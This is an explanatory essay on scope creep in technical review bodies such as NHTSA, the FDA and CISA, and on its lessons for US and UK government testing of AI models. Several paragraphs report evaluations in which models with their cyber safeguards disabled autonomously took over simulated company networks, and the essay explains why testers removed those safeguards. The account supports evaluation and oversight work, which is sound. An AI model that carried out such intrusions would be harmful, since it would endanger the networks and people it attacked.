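# Scope creep in technical review bodies and its lessons for government testing of AI

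## Technical review bodies and government testing of AI models

A technical review body is a public body that answers a technical question about a product, transaction or activity, such as whether a cinema is a fire risk, whether a radio transmitter will interfere with others nearby, or whether the foreign buyer of a factory would gain access to military secrets. Governments create such bodies because legislators and ministers cannot answer these questions themselves. Some have kept to their original question for decades, while others have ended up judging what the public may watch, steering industry or serving the interests of the officials above them. Since 2023 governments have been setting up bodies like these to test AI models, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would make some of that testing compulsory.

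Car safety is a simple example. Staff of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash cars into walls with dummies inside and measure what the collision does to the dummies. Government researchers then analyse the data, share it with the public and prescribe national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts. The technical question is how well a car protects people in a crash, and neither the maker's politics nor the car's effect on the trade balance changes the answer.

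### Measuring, advising and blocking

The least powerful of these bodies only measure. NHTSA's crash ratings, for example, inform buyers, but a car with a poor rating stays on sale. Other bodies advise. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, which regulators and airlines may decline to make. A few bodies have gatekeeping power, which is the power to stop or delay something until the body or its superior consents. The Food and Drug Administration has this power because no company may sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. The committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies has it too. Only the president can prohibit a purchase, but few buyers want to close a deal while the committee is still reviewing it.

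An agency can hold different powers for different jobs. NHTSA rates cars, sets binding standards and can order recalls, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. A body can also have more influence than its formal powers suggest. If insurers or another agency make a measuring body's result a condition of doing business, a bad measurement can hold up a product just as a refused permit would.

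### The legal instruments

A body's powers depend on legal instruments that differ in who writes them, whom they bind and how easy they are to undo.

A body's charter is the text that creates it and states its purpose. NHTSA does its safety work under an act of Congress whose purpose is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause, and only Congress can change that act. Many bodies have a weaker charter, such as an executive order, which the next president can revoke with a signature, or terms of reference, which a minister issues and can rewrite.

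A regulation is a general rule that an agency makes under powers granted by a statute. In the United States, the agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and give reasons for the final version, which then binds everyone it covers. Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity, and the agency lifts the ban for each applicant who satisfies it.

Licensing can move much faster than rule-making. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to the AI company Anthropic, requiring an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The requirement covered access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

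Informal guidance is advice without legal force, such as a manual or a letter explaining how an agency reads the rules. In December 2026, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was taking comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help an AI model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Developers will not have to follow the final version. Guidance appeals to agencies largely because it is quick to write. A company that needs an agency's goodwill for its next licence may treat its guidance as binding anyway, and will struggle to challenge it in court because it is not formally an order.

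An appropriations rider is a clause that legislators attach to a spending law, usually to bar an agency from spending money on a particular activity. In the spending laws for fiscal years 1996 to 2001, Congress used riders to stop NHTSA from tightening fuel-economy standards. The agency still had the legal authority to tighten them but could not spend money on doing so. Such a rider ordinarily lapses with the spending law, so its supporters have to get it passed again every year.

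In judicial review, a court checks whether an agency stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons, but does not redo the technical work. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not properly explained why it gave up on airbags. Review requires a decision to challenge and someone willing to sue, and it takes time. If an agency delays a company's product launch by a month, a favourable judgment two years later may be worth very little to the company.

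### What a capability evaluation is

Governments mostly test frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. They usually run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 1, 2026, is a good example of government testing of AI models. It describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that AISI staff built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The testers had two OpenAI models attack it with their cyber safeguards disabled.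 These safeguards are the training and filters that make a public model refuse to help a hacker. The testers disabled them because the test would otherwise have largely measured refusals, rather than what the models could do for someone who had got past the safeguards.

Both models took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 out of 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The first model to complete the institute's easier network, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*).

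These numbers need interpretation. The Zero Energy results come from models with their safeguards disabled, so they do not describe the versions the public can use. The Decoder noted that the networks in the April tests had no active defenders or security monitoring, and it is unclear how Mythos Preview would have fared against a company that was watching for it. In the same tests, AISI found that the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so its score partly depended on the limit the testers chose. Mythos also failed a simulation of industrial control equipment, but the testers learned little about its skill with industrial systems because it got stuck in the ordinary office network on the way. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, adds that evaluators have to read through hundreds of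 pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or merely brute-forced it, and whether a failure came from a faulty question.

Some evaluations are more like written exams. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testers. The questions involve knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and experts rated how serious each one was. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. Typical accuracy was around 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. The models' own ratings often differed from the experts', and models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

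DualChem involves more human judgement than the network test does, because someone had to decide which questions were dangerous and how a responsible model should treat them. The government also chose the subject, chemistry, when Scale asked where to begin. The questions are kept secret, with good reason, because a model that has seen a test in training will get an inflated score. But this also means that outsiders cannot easily check the questions.

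Neither kind of test determines whether a model should be released. The British result measures hacking ability under stated conditions. Whether the model should go on sale, with which safeguards and to whom, depends on how much risk a government will accept. A testing body that starts answering these questions has moved from measuring to advising or blocking.

### CAISI in the United States

American testing falls largely to a small office inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency that has traditionally worked on measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to IFP, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its mandate towards national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Administration officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift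 towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. By late October 2026, after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Most writing about the office still calls it CAISI.

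NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's official tasks. They include voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI is also to assess the state of international competition and examine Chinese and other rival systems, including for hidden backdoors. Its staff are to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed support for AI adoption throughout the US economy among the office's focus areas. CAISI's official duties therefore already combine testing with trade advocacy.

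AI developers take part in government testing by agreement. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release. They build on earlier agreements, which the parties renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives. Brundage and colleagues found a general weakness in such arrangements: outside assessors usually gain access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results are published.

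CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, with up to $10 million from Congress and the rest from the first half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP, which wants a larger budget for the office, estimates that it would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it and $26 million for a minimal version. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. With several times more work than it can fund, the office has to leave most of its tasks undone, and whoever directs it chooses which ones.

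No statute defines CAISI's role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal obligation to listen to CAISI. In the case of the export controls on Mythos and Fable, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on what happened. Because the commerce secretary's latest announcement sets the office's charter, a new secretary could redirect it without asking Congress.

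On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the office into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. There has been no public sign of a floor vote since, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. MeriTalk reported in January that Obernolte wants continuity, so that successive administrations do not each create a new agency.

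In November 2026 ABC News reported that the US government's AI testing office had no permanent director and had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed. It also reported, citing two former officials, that the office's staff had been asked by the White House to report to the White House informally. The office may not have stopped publishing entirely, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

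### UK AISI

The British institute also dates from 2023, and it also dropped "safety" from its name, in February 2025, when the government said its work would not focus on bias or free speech. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems.

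Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. In mid-2026, Transformer reported that it had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News reported an eightfold funding gap, but counted only the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress. The gap is likely to grow because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October.

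UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers and, like CAISI, cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. Ministers could also change its remit without a vote in Parliament. It still has influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in safety documents for their 2026 models, credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Whether this arrangement can last is now being debated in London. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

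### From voluntary testing to a legal duty

Neither government has given its main testing office gatekeeping power over AI models. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, gives the voluntary arrangement some written protection. It set up a framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national-security assessments, and it states that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. A later president could revoke the order, and Congress can override it.

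Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. According to Mills, it would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency full access before release, so that the agency could check whether a model might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have government-licensed private organisations assess developers.

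The list of dangers in the Gottheimer bill is short and technical. Several older bodies also began with a few technical tasks and now do a good deal more. If testing AI models becomes a legal duty, what will keep it to its original purpose?

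## What counts as scope creep

People use "mission creep" for almost any growth in an agency. *Mission Creep*, a glossary entry from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, applies the phrase to any expansion of a programme beyond its original focus, which would include growth that a legislature debated and voted for. The National Taxpayers Union's *"Mission Creep" Leads to Costly Duplication and Ineffectiveness* comes closer to a useful definition, because it limits the complaint to agencies that expand "without Congressional or executive approval". But executive approval is a weak check, because a president who wants an agency to do more will readily give it.

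In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), Dutch law professor Bert-Jaap Koops gives a more careful definition for databases that end up serving new purposes. Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system does. According to the summary in Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, it differs from innovation because nobody sufficiently acknowledges that the change is a transformation and needs discussion.

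The authority that wrote a public body's charter should decide whether to widen the body's remit. Scope creep is therefore a widening of the remit beyond the charter's purpose without a new decision by that authority.

### The four parts of a charter

"Beyond its purpose" is still too vague for two readers to agree on a case. It helps to split the charter into four parts and compare each with what the body does. In the case of NHTSA, the car safety agency, they look like this:

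- **Object:** what the body examines, which for NHTSA is motor vehicles.
- **Harm:** what the body guards against, here death and injury on the road.
- **Power:** what the body can do about it, such as publishing ratings, setting standards and ordering recalls.
- **Standard of decision:** the question that settles a case, roughly whether a car gives a practicable minimum of protection.

NHTSA would widen the object of its testing if it began crash-testing low-speed electric bicycles, which Congress has assigned to another agency. It would widen the harms it considers if it marked cars down for collecting drivers' data, and its power if it kept new models off the market until it had tested them. It would widen its standard if it demanded the safest available design.

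Scope creep occurs when a review body goes beyond its charter without a fresh decision to allow it. Widening any one of the objects it reviews, the harms it considers, the powers it uses or the standard it applies is enough. Creep is measured against the charter, not last year's practice, so an agency that finally takes up a neglected duty is not creeping. A fresh decision is a written one in which the charter's author openly accepts the change. Renewing the budget without comment does not count, because legislators may not know what the money pays for.

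Whether a change counts as scope creep depends largely on who makes it. The commerce secretary's redirection of CAISI in 2025 was a large change, but it was not scope creep, because the secretary also writes the office's charter. Such an office can hardly creep in the strict sense, but the secretary can still widen its remit.

### Four things that are not scope creep

Legislated expansion is a widening of a review body's scope that the legislature openly votes for. It may be unwise, but its opponents had a chance to argue and vote against it.

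Capture means that a regulated industry steers its regulator. If car makers persuaded NHTSA to go easy on a dangerous design, the agency would be doing its job badly without expanding its scope. Capture can lead to scope creep, for instance when established firms press a regulator to extend its licensing requirements to new competitors.

Politicisation means using a technical body to serve the aims of those in office. An administrator who held back a bad crash rating until after an election would be politicising NHTSA without changing any of the four parts of its charter. Shah (2023), a legal scholar, argues that presidents have let their own policy agendas displace the purposes of the laws they execute, and proposes that Congress, the courts and the agencies push them back towards those purposes.

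Finally, a body may apply an old purpose to a new product. Congress did not have lithium batteries in mind when it passed the car safety law in 1966, but an electric car is a motor vehicle, and a battery fire after a crash can injure people. Similarly, a government tester whose charter covers cyberattacks can properly examine a model that breaks into networks by phoning employees and tricking them out of their passwords, but grading the model's political opinions would be scope creep.

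### Drug effectiveness, 1962

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first reviewed new drugs only for safety. A 1938 act required companies to prove a drug safe before selling it across state lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). The act did not specify which tests companies had to run, but officials could block a drug or delay it by asking for more data, according to the FDA's history.

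Then thalidomide, a tranquilizer sold in Europe, caused deaths and birth defects. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to also show that a drug worked, through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies by qualified experts.

The object stayed the same, since the FDA was still reviewing drugs. The harm it guarded against expanded from poisoning to include useless treatment. Its power also grew. Companies had been free to sell a drug if a set period passed without an objection, but now they had to wait for approval. The standard for its decisions expanded from safety alone to safety and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.

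Three of the four parts widened, but this was legislated expansion, because Congress had written the charter and both houses passed the change unanimously. According to an archived FDA page, FDA staff had drafted some of the provisions, but a body may ask for a wider remit as long as the charter's author makes the decision. In 1996, by contrast, the FDA asserted authority over cigarettes without a new vote in Congress.

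The definition also applies to decisions that drug reviewers could have made before 1962. Refusing a toxic drug because it had no benefit to justify the danger would have been a safety judgment, but refusing a harmless sugar pill because it didn't work would have been scope creep, even if the refusal was sensible.

### Calvert Cliffs, 1971

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American nuclear power plants, did not want a wider remit. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, named after a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay, challenged the rules that the commission had written to comply with NEPA. Until shortly before the ruling in that case, the commission had evaluated only radiation, as Resources (1971) reported.

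In July 1971, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the committee in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that courts can make agencies follow NEPA's procedures. The commission could no longer "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for someone to raise an environmental objection at a hearing. It had to do its own review of environmental effects other than radiation, and weigh each plant's economic and technical benefits against its environmental harm.

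The commission still granted or refused permits for nuclear plants, so the object and the power stayed the same. The harms it considered widened from radiation to environmental damage generally, such as the effect of a plant's hot cooling water on a bay. The standard changed from a fairly technical question about radiation to a balance of costs and benefits.

Congress legislated this expansion too. NEPA had made environmental protection "an integral part of the Atomic Energy Commission's basic mandate", as Wright put it in *Calvert Cliffs*, and the commission had been working within a narrower remit than the law gave it. The members of Congress who voted for NEPA may not have been thinking about nuclear plants, but they applied the law to all federal agencies, including the commission. If Wright had instead found the new duty in some vague phrase about the public interest in the commission's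 original statute, it would have been scope creep, because a court would have widened the remit, even though the commission itself resisted.

A review body can move beyond technical questions even when Congress approves its wider scope. Reviewers can use a Geiger counter to check whether a plant leaks radiation, but deciding how much harm to fish is acceptable for a given amount of electricity requires a value judgment.

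### CISA and false statements about elections

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure, traces its election work to January 2017, when the outgoing secretary, Jeh Johnson, classed election infrastructure as critical. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017), Johnson listed polling places, storage sites, voter databases and voting machines, and promised help only to state and local officials who asked for it. Christy McCormick, a federal election commissioner, was still concerned, and in *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick* (2017) called the scope "vast" and quoted the department's definition, which covered "information" and "capabilities" as well as physical assets and technologies.

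Congress gave CISA its name and charter in the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*. The act lists eleven responsibilities for the director, none of which mentions elections or false statements. The last one covers any other duties "delegated by the Secretary". But under the act's rule of construction, a clause that sets out what a law must not be taken to authorise, the secretary gained no new authority. A secretary could therefore give CISA only jobs that the department already had the power to do.

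*DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, describes how CISA's work on disinformation expanded. In 2018 the department set up a task force on foreign influence, and CISA began telling social media platforms about false posts on voting. In January 2021 CISA turned the task force into a team of 15 people with a broader brief. An official told the auditors that the team countered "all types of disinformation" so that it could respond to current events.

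| Part of the charter | The 2018 act | Election work from 2018 | Wider team from January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Computer networks and critical infrastructure | Statements about voting | Statements on topics of the day, including COVID-19 and 5G |
| Harm | Attacks on systems, and their failure | Misled voters | Also vaccine hesitancy and public mistrust |
| Power | Coordination, advice and technical help | Passing reports of posts to platforms | The same until mid-2022, plus public information campaigns |
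| Standard of decision | Is the system at risk? | Is the statement false? | Is it false, or true but misleading? |

The last cell reflects CISA's category of "malinformation", which it defined as fact used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate.

The 2018 step has a reasonable defence, since a message that gives voters the wrong election date can keep them from voting just as a hacked voter database can. But the "information" in the department's definition was information that enables officials to register voters and count votes, which most naturally means things like voter rolls. Online posts about an election by members of the public are a different kind of information, and judging whether they are true takes a different skill from finding security flaws in software.

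Both steps were scope creep, but the 2021 step is the clearer case. The inspector general's auditors noted that CISA could counter disinformation only where it threatened cybersecurity or critical infrastructure. Health care and communications are among the sixteen critical sectors, so CISA could argue that rumours about vaccines and 5G qualify, but by that reasoning almost any falsehood threatens some sector and the limit excludes little. Congress had not voted for the change.

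It is less clear whether CISA's power also widened. CISA passed on reports from others, such as election officials, to platforms, a practice it called "switchboarding". In its emails, it stated that it would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", whatever a platform decided. But it also warned in the same notice that it might share the information with law enforcement or intelligence agencies, which a nervous platform could have taken as pressure.

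#### The lawsuit and the retreat

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in 2022, arguing that the government had pressured platforms into censorship. Lower courts largely agreed. In the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), six of the nine justices ruled that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had been acting against false claims about elections since 2016. The plaintiffs could not show that federal officials were likely to cause the removal of their posts in future. The majority therefore did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment or whether CISA had gone beyond its statute.

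The Heritage Foundation's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Exposed for "Ministry of Truth" Dirty Work* blames "definitional sleight of hand" for stretching cybersecurity to cover domestic speech. The inspector general's account supports a good part of this claim, but there is much less evidence that CISA got particular posts removed. ABC News' *The Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in a social media dispute* quotes CISA's director, Jen Easterly, as saying the agency "does not and has never censored speech". Easterly may be right, but an agency can exceed its charter without censoring anyone.

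CISA had stopped switchboarding by mid-2022. It never told auditors why it stopped contacting the platforms, according to CyberScoop's *OIG audit calls for more clarity from CISA, DHS on disinformation mission*. After the Supreme Court's ruling, it resumed contact without trying to influence what the platforms removed.

The Trump administration went much further. Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025) reported that the administration halted CISA's election security support during an internal review and ended funding for a system that monitored threats to elections. CISA also moved against employees who had worked on misinformation. In March 2026 the government settled the original lawsuit. The terms, quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, forbid CISA from threatening platforms with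 punishment or dictating their moderation decisions. They limit CISA's power but not the object or the harm, so an agency that forwarded reports without threats might well comply.

By then CISA's remit was narrower than Congress wanted. In April 2026 Congress told the agency to continue its election security programme, including the free threat-sharing centre for local election offices, which had lost its funding. In September Senator Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle complained in a letter (Senator Padilla's office, 2026) that none of the $39.6 million had reached the centre. The cuts had affected the technical help that states originally asked for as well as the work on false statements.

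### Whether creep is always bad

The best argument for scope creep is that threats can develop faster than legislatures act. According to an archived FDA paper, the agency reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found that about a third of them did not work. Patients had taken these drugs for up to 24 years, and the agency had lacked a clear mandate to refuse them. If reviewers had quietly started asking for proof of effectiveness in 1945, probably only the sellers would have been worse off.

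Officials also do not necessarily treat a loose statute as a licence to do what they like. *Working with Statutes*, a study based on interviews with dozens of agency officials, describes them as custodians who stay close to the text and let their sense of the agency's mission evolve, though officials may describe themselves too favourably. Lee (2019) adds that keeping each agency to one core mission can be expensive, because agencies then have to coordinate with one another or duplicate work. Lee's argument is about how to design an agency's jurisdiction, so it supports writing a broader charter but gives an agency no reason to broaden its own.

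Adaptation should happen openly. A 2014 column in Above the Law, a legal news site, states that an agency must get its authority from Congress and "cannot change the scope of its own authority". Openness also matters in practice because the officials who decide that a new task fits the old purpose often gain staff and importance from it. An open decision also gives the new task defenders. The effectiveness requirement is still in force 64 years later, whereas CISA's work on false statements lasted only a few years and damaged its technical work as it ended.

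Two cases cannot prove this, and drug trials never divided the parties as election rumours did. Congress gave its clear instruction in 1962 only after a disaster, and its 2026 instruction did not get the money to the election centre. Even so, asking first seems worth the delay in most cases.

The delay may do the most harm in AI testing. Models beat the UK institute's hardest simulated network within about eight months of first completing its easier one, so a list of dangers that Congress writes this year could be out of date by next year. One compromise would be to let a testing body study a new danger and publish its findings, but require a new decision before it gains any power to block a model over that danger. CISA's experience suggests that even this needs care, because the emails it forwarded helped draw it into a lawsuit even though it had no power to remove posts.

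## Why agencies widen their remit, and why some do not

CISA's staff began working on rumours about vaccines without a vote in Congress, while the Atomic Energy Commission considered only radiation until a court forced it to consider more than that. A good theory of scope creep should explain both cases. Most available theories are about agency growth in general, so they cover legislated expansion as well as creep.

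### Officials who want bigger budgets

The economist William Niskanen offered the best-known explanation in 1971. As Friedman summarizes it in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, officials become more important as they control more money, and only they know what their work costs.

Suppose a legislature values 10 product tests a year at $50 million, 20 tests at $75 million and 30 tests at $92 million, and each test costs $3 million. Ten tests would give the legislature the largest surplus, with $50 million of value for $30 million. But the testing office wants the largest budget it can get, so it offers 30 tests for $90 million and claims that 10 would cost $49 million and 20 would cost $74 million. The legislature cannot check these figures, so it buys 30 tests, which seem to give it the largest surplus.

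The political scientist James Q. Wilson found that agencies often turn down new tasks that come with money. This is evidence against this theory, which implies that officials should welcome them.

Statistical tests have also given Niskanen's model little support. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared the model's implications for how strongly public spending responds to prices and how many people governments hire with existing research, and found support for neither. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) calls the overall record mixed, partly because any test has to make an assumption about how closely the legislature watches the agency. Niskanen (1996), in *Пересмотр*, the Russian translation of an essay reassessing the theory, conceded that the original version was clearly incomplete.

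### Reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter emphasises reputation rather than money. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define an agency's reputation as what its many audiences believe about its abilities, intentions, history and mission. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) argues that politicians will defer to an agency, even when they prefer a different policy, if it seems able to do something no other body can and has supporters in many different camps.

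In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Agriculture Department, persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own. The Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, had denounced the plan two years earlier, but Pinchot had won over groups as different as the Sierra Club and western ranchers' organisations. Congress approved that expansion by law, but Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that, according to Carpenter, Congress had not contemplated in the 1905 act. If Carpenter is right, Pinchot widened the bureau's power without a new decision by Congress. Angry members of Congress could do little because the public trusted the foresters.

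A strong reputation can also protect an agency from politicisation. The Post Office had become a feared moral police force that pursued pornography and lotteries. After 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use it against their political opponents, but postal officials refused.

A body that widened its remit against politicians' wishes despite a poor reputation would count against Carpenter's theory, as would a widely admired body that politicians easily reined in. The three departments Carpenter studied include one failure, the Interior Department. It controlled vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, yet Carpenter ranks it as perhaps the feeblest agency of its time. The theory is still hard to test, because researchers may be tempted to infer a strong reputation from an agency's success. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2019),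 in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, also point out that scholars do not agree on how to define or measure an agency's autonomy.

### Politicians with a task to assign

Often someone outside the agency wants it to do more. Ting (2002) notes in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* that Congress created 246 agencies between 1924 and 1973, but also gave many new tasks to existing agencies.

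Ting's model explains when a legislature should combine tasks in one agency. Suppose staff would put less effort into two tasks than the legislature wants. If one agency has both tasks, the legislature can promise it a reward, such as lighter oversight, only if it succeeds at both, which gives staff a reason not to neglect either. But if staff care more about one task than the legislature does, they will shift the shared budget towards it, and the legislature does better to set up separate agencies with separate budgets. So legislators have the most reason to add tasks to agencies that are reluctant to do them.

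Ting's model leaves out gatekeeping power, but it is especially convenient to give a new task to a body that can hold up a permit. Companies already have to apply to it and send it documents, so legislators can attach another condition to the permit without building a new office. Congress did this to the Atomic Energy Commission through the National Environmental Policy Act. A president can do it without Congress if the body's statute is loose enough.

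This explanation would be wrong if bodies without a gate gained new tasks just as often. CISA had no gate and still gained a new task, so a gate is not necessary for a remit to grow, though it may make growth more likely.

### Blame after disasters

A reviewer who approves a harmful drug will face hearings and bad press, but is rarely blamed when patients die waiting for a good one, because few people know that earlier approval would have saved them. Reviewers therefore have a reason to ask for more evidence than their charter requires. After a disaster, legislators who want to be seen acting also have a reason to give reviewers more power, as Congress did after thalidomide.

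Agencies can also use their failures to justify asking for more resources. In 2014 an intruder ran through much of the White House before an off-duty agent caught him, and the Secret Service first responded by suggesting that it needed more resources, according to Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*.

Blame would explain very little about why agencies widen their remits if they did so as quickly in quiet years as after disasters. Blame can also discourage them from expanding. Wilson argued that officials avoid new tasks partly because each one is another opportunity to fail.

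### Vague standards and the drift model

Officials can act on any of these motives more easily if their charter is vague, because they can fit new tasks into its wording. In their influential 1989 article *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that legislators can best protect the bargain behind a law by specifying in it exactly what the agency is to achieve and how. That does not work where the facts keep changing or only experts understand them, and those conditions are usually why the legislators wanted an expert agency.

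A vague charter does not always lead to creep. If it did, the Interior Department, with its wide formal authority, should have grown powerful.

The article is best known for its model of why legislators often cannot correct agency drift, which occurs when an agency departs from what the legislators agreed. The original model has two policy dimensions, such as how strict pollution rules are and how far they favour established factories over new ones, but a one-dimensional version shows the same mechanism.

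Strictness can be measured on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no rules. The scale could equally measure how many kinds of harm a body reviews. In this example, the House wants 2 and the Senate wants 6. Each chamber prefers outcomes closer to its ideal, and each can block a bill. The example leaves out the president for now.

Before there is a law, policy is at 0 on a scale of strictness. The House prefers 2, so it will accept nothing stricter than 4, which is as far from 2 as 0 is. The Senate wants the strictest law it can get, so suppose the two agree on 4. They then give the job of carrying out the law to an agency whose officials want 9.

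If the agency enforces the law at 9, both chambers will want to change it and can pass a new law. So the agency enforces it at 6 instead. The House would like to return to 4, but the Senate has exactly what it wanted and will block any change, so the agency's move stands even though everyone can see it.

If a president who wants 8 can also veto bills, and Congress cannot override the veto, the agency can set policy at 8, because the president will veto any bill that moves it away from there. In general, an agency that wants stricter rules than anyone else can make them as strict as the strictest veto holder wants. Another veto holder who wanted 5 would make no difference, but one who wanted 9 would let the agency set the policy it wants.

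When an agency goes too far, Congress may correct it without restoring the original bargain. If the president had no say, the House and Senate would certainly correct a policy of 9. But the Senate would accept anything stricter than 3 as an improvement, so the new law could land almost anywhere between 3 and 6, depending on which chamber bargained better.

At 6, policy is further from the House's ideal than it was with no law, so a House that had foreseen the drift would have rejected the bill or insisted on limits in advance. McCubbins and colleagues use this risk to explain why legislators require agencies to announce their plans, hear objections and compile a written record. These steps slow the agency and alert the people who would lose from a new policy, so they can complain to their representatives before it takes effect.

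The article's main example is air pollution law. Courts ruled that the 1970 clean air amendments required the government to prevent significant deterioration of air quality, even where the air was still clean. The article argues that Congress had not anticipated this ruling and could not substantially reverse it, because enough of those who could veto a change preferred the new policy. In 1977 Congress instead tightened the Environmental Protection Agency's rulemaking procedures.

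Procedures such as public comment may not protect the people legislators meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency in charge was more responsive to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

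#### What happens if nobody agrees

The agency's advantage depends on its policy staying in force when the veto holders cannot agree. In a later survey, *The Political Economy of Law*, McNollgast (the three scholars' joint pen name) calls the outcome when no new law passes the "reversionary policy". For an agency's annual budget, that outcome is usually zero.

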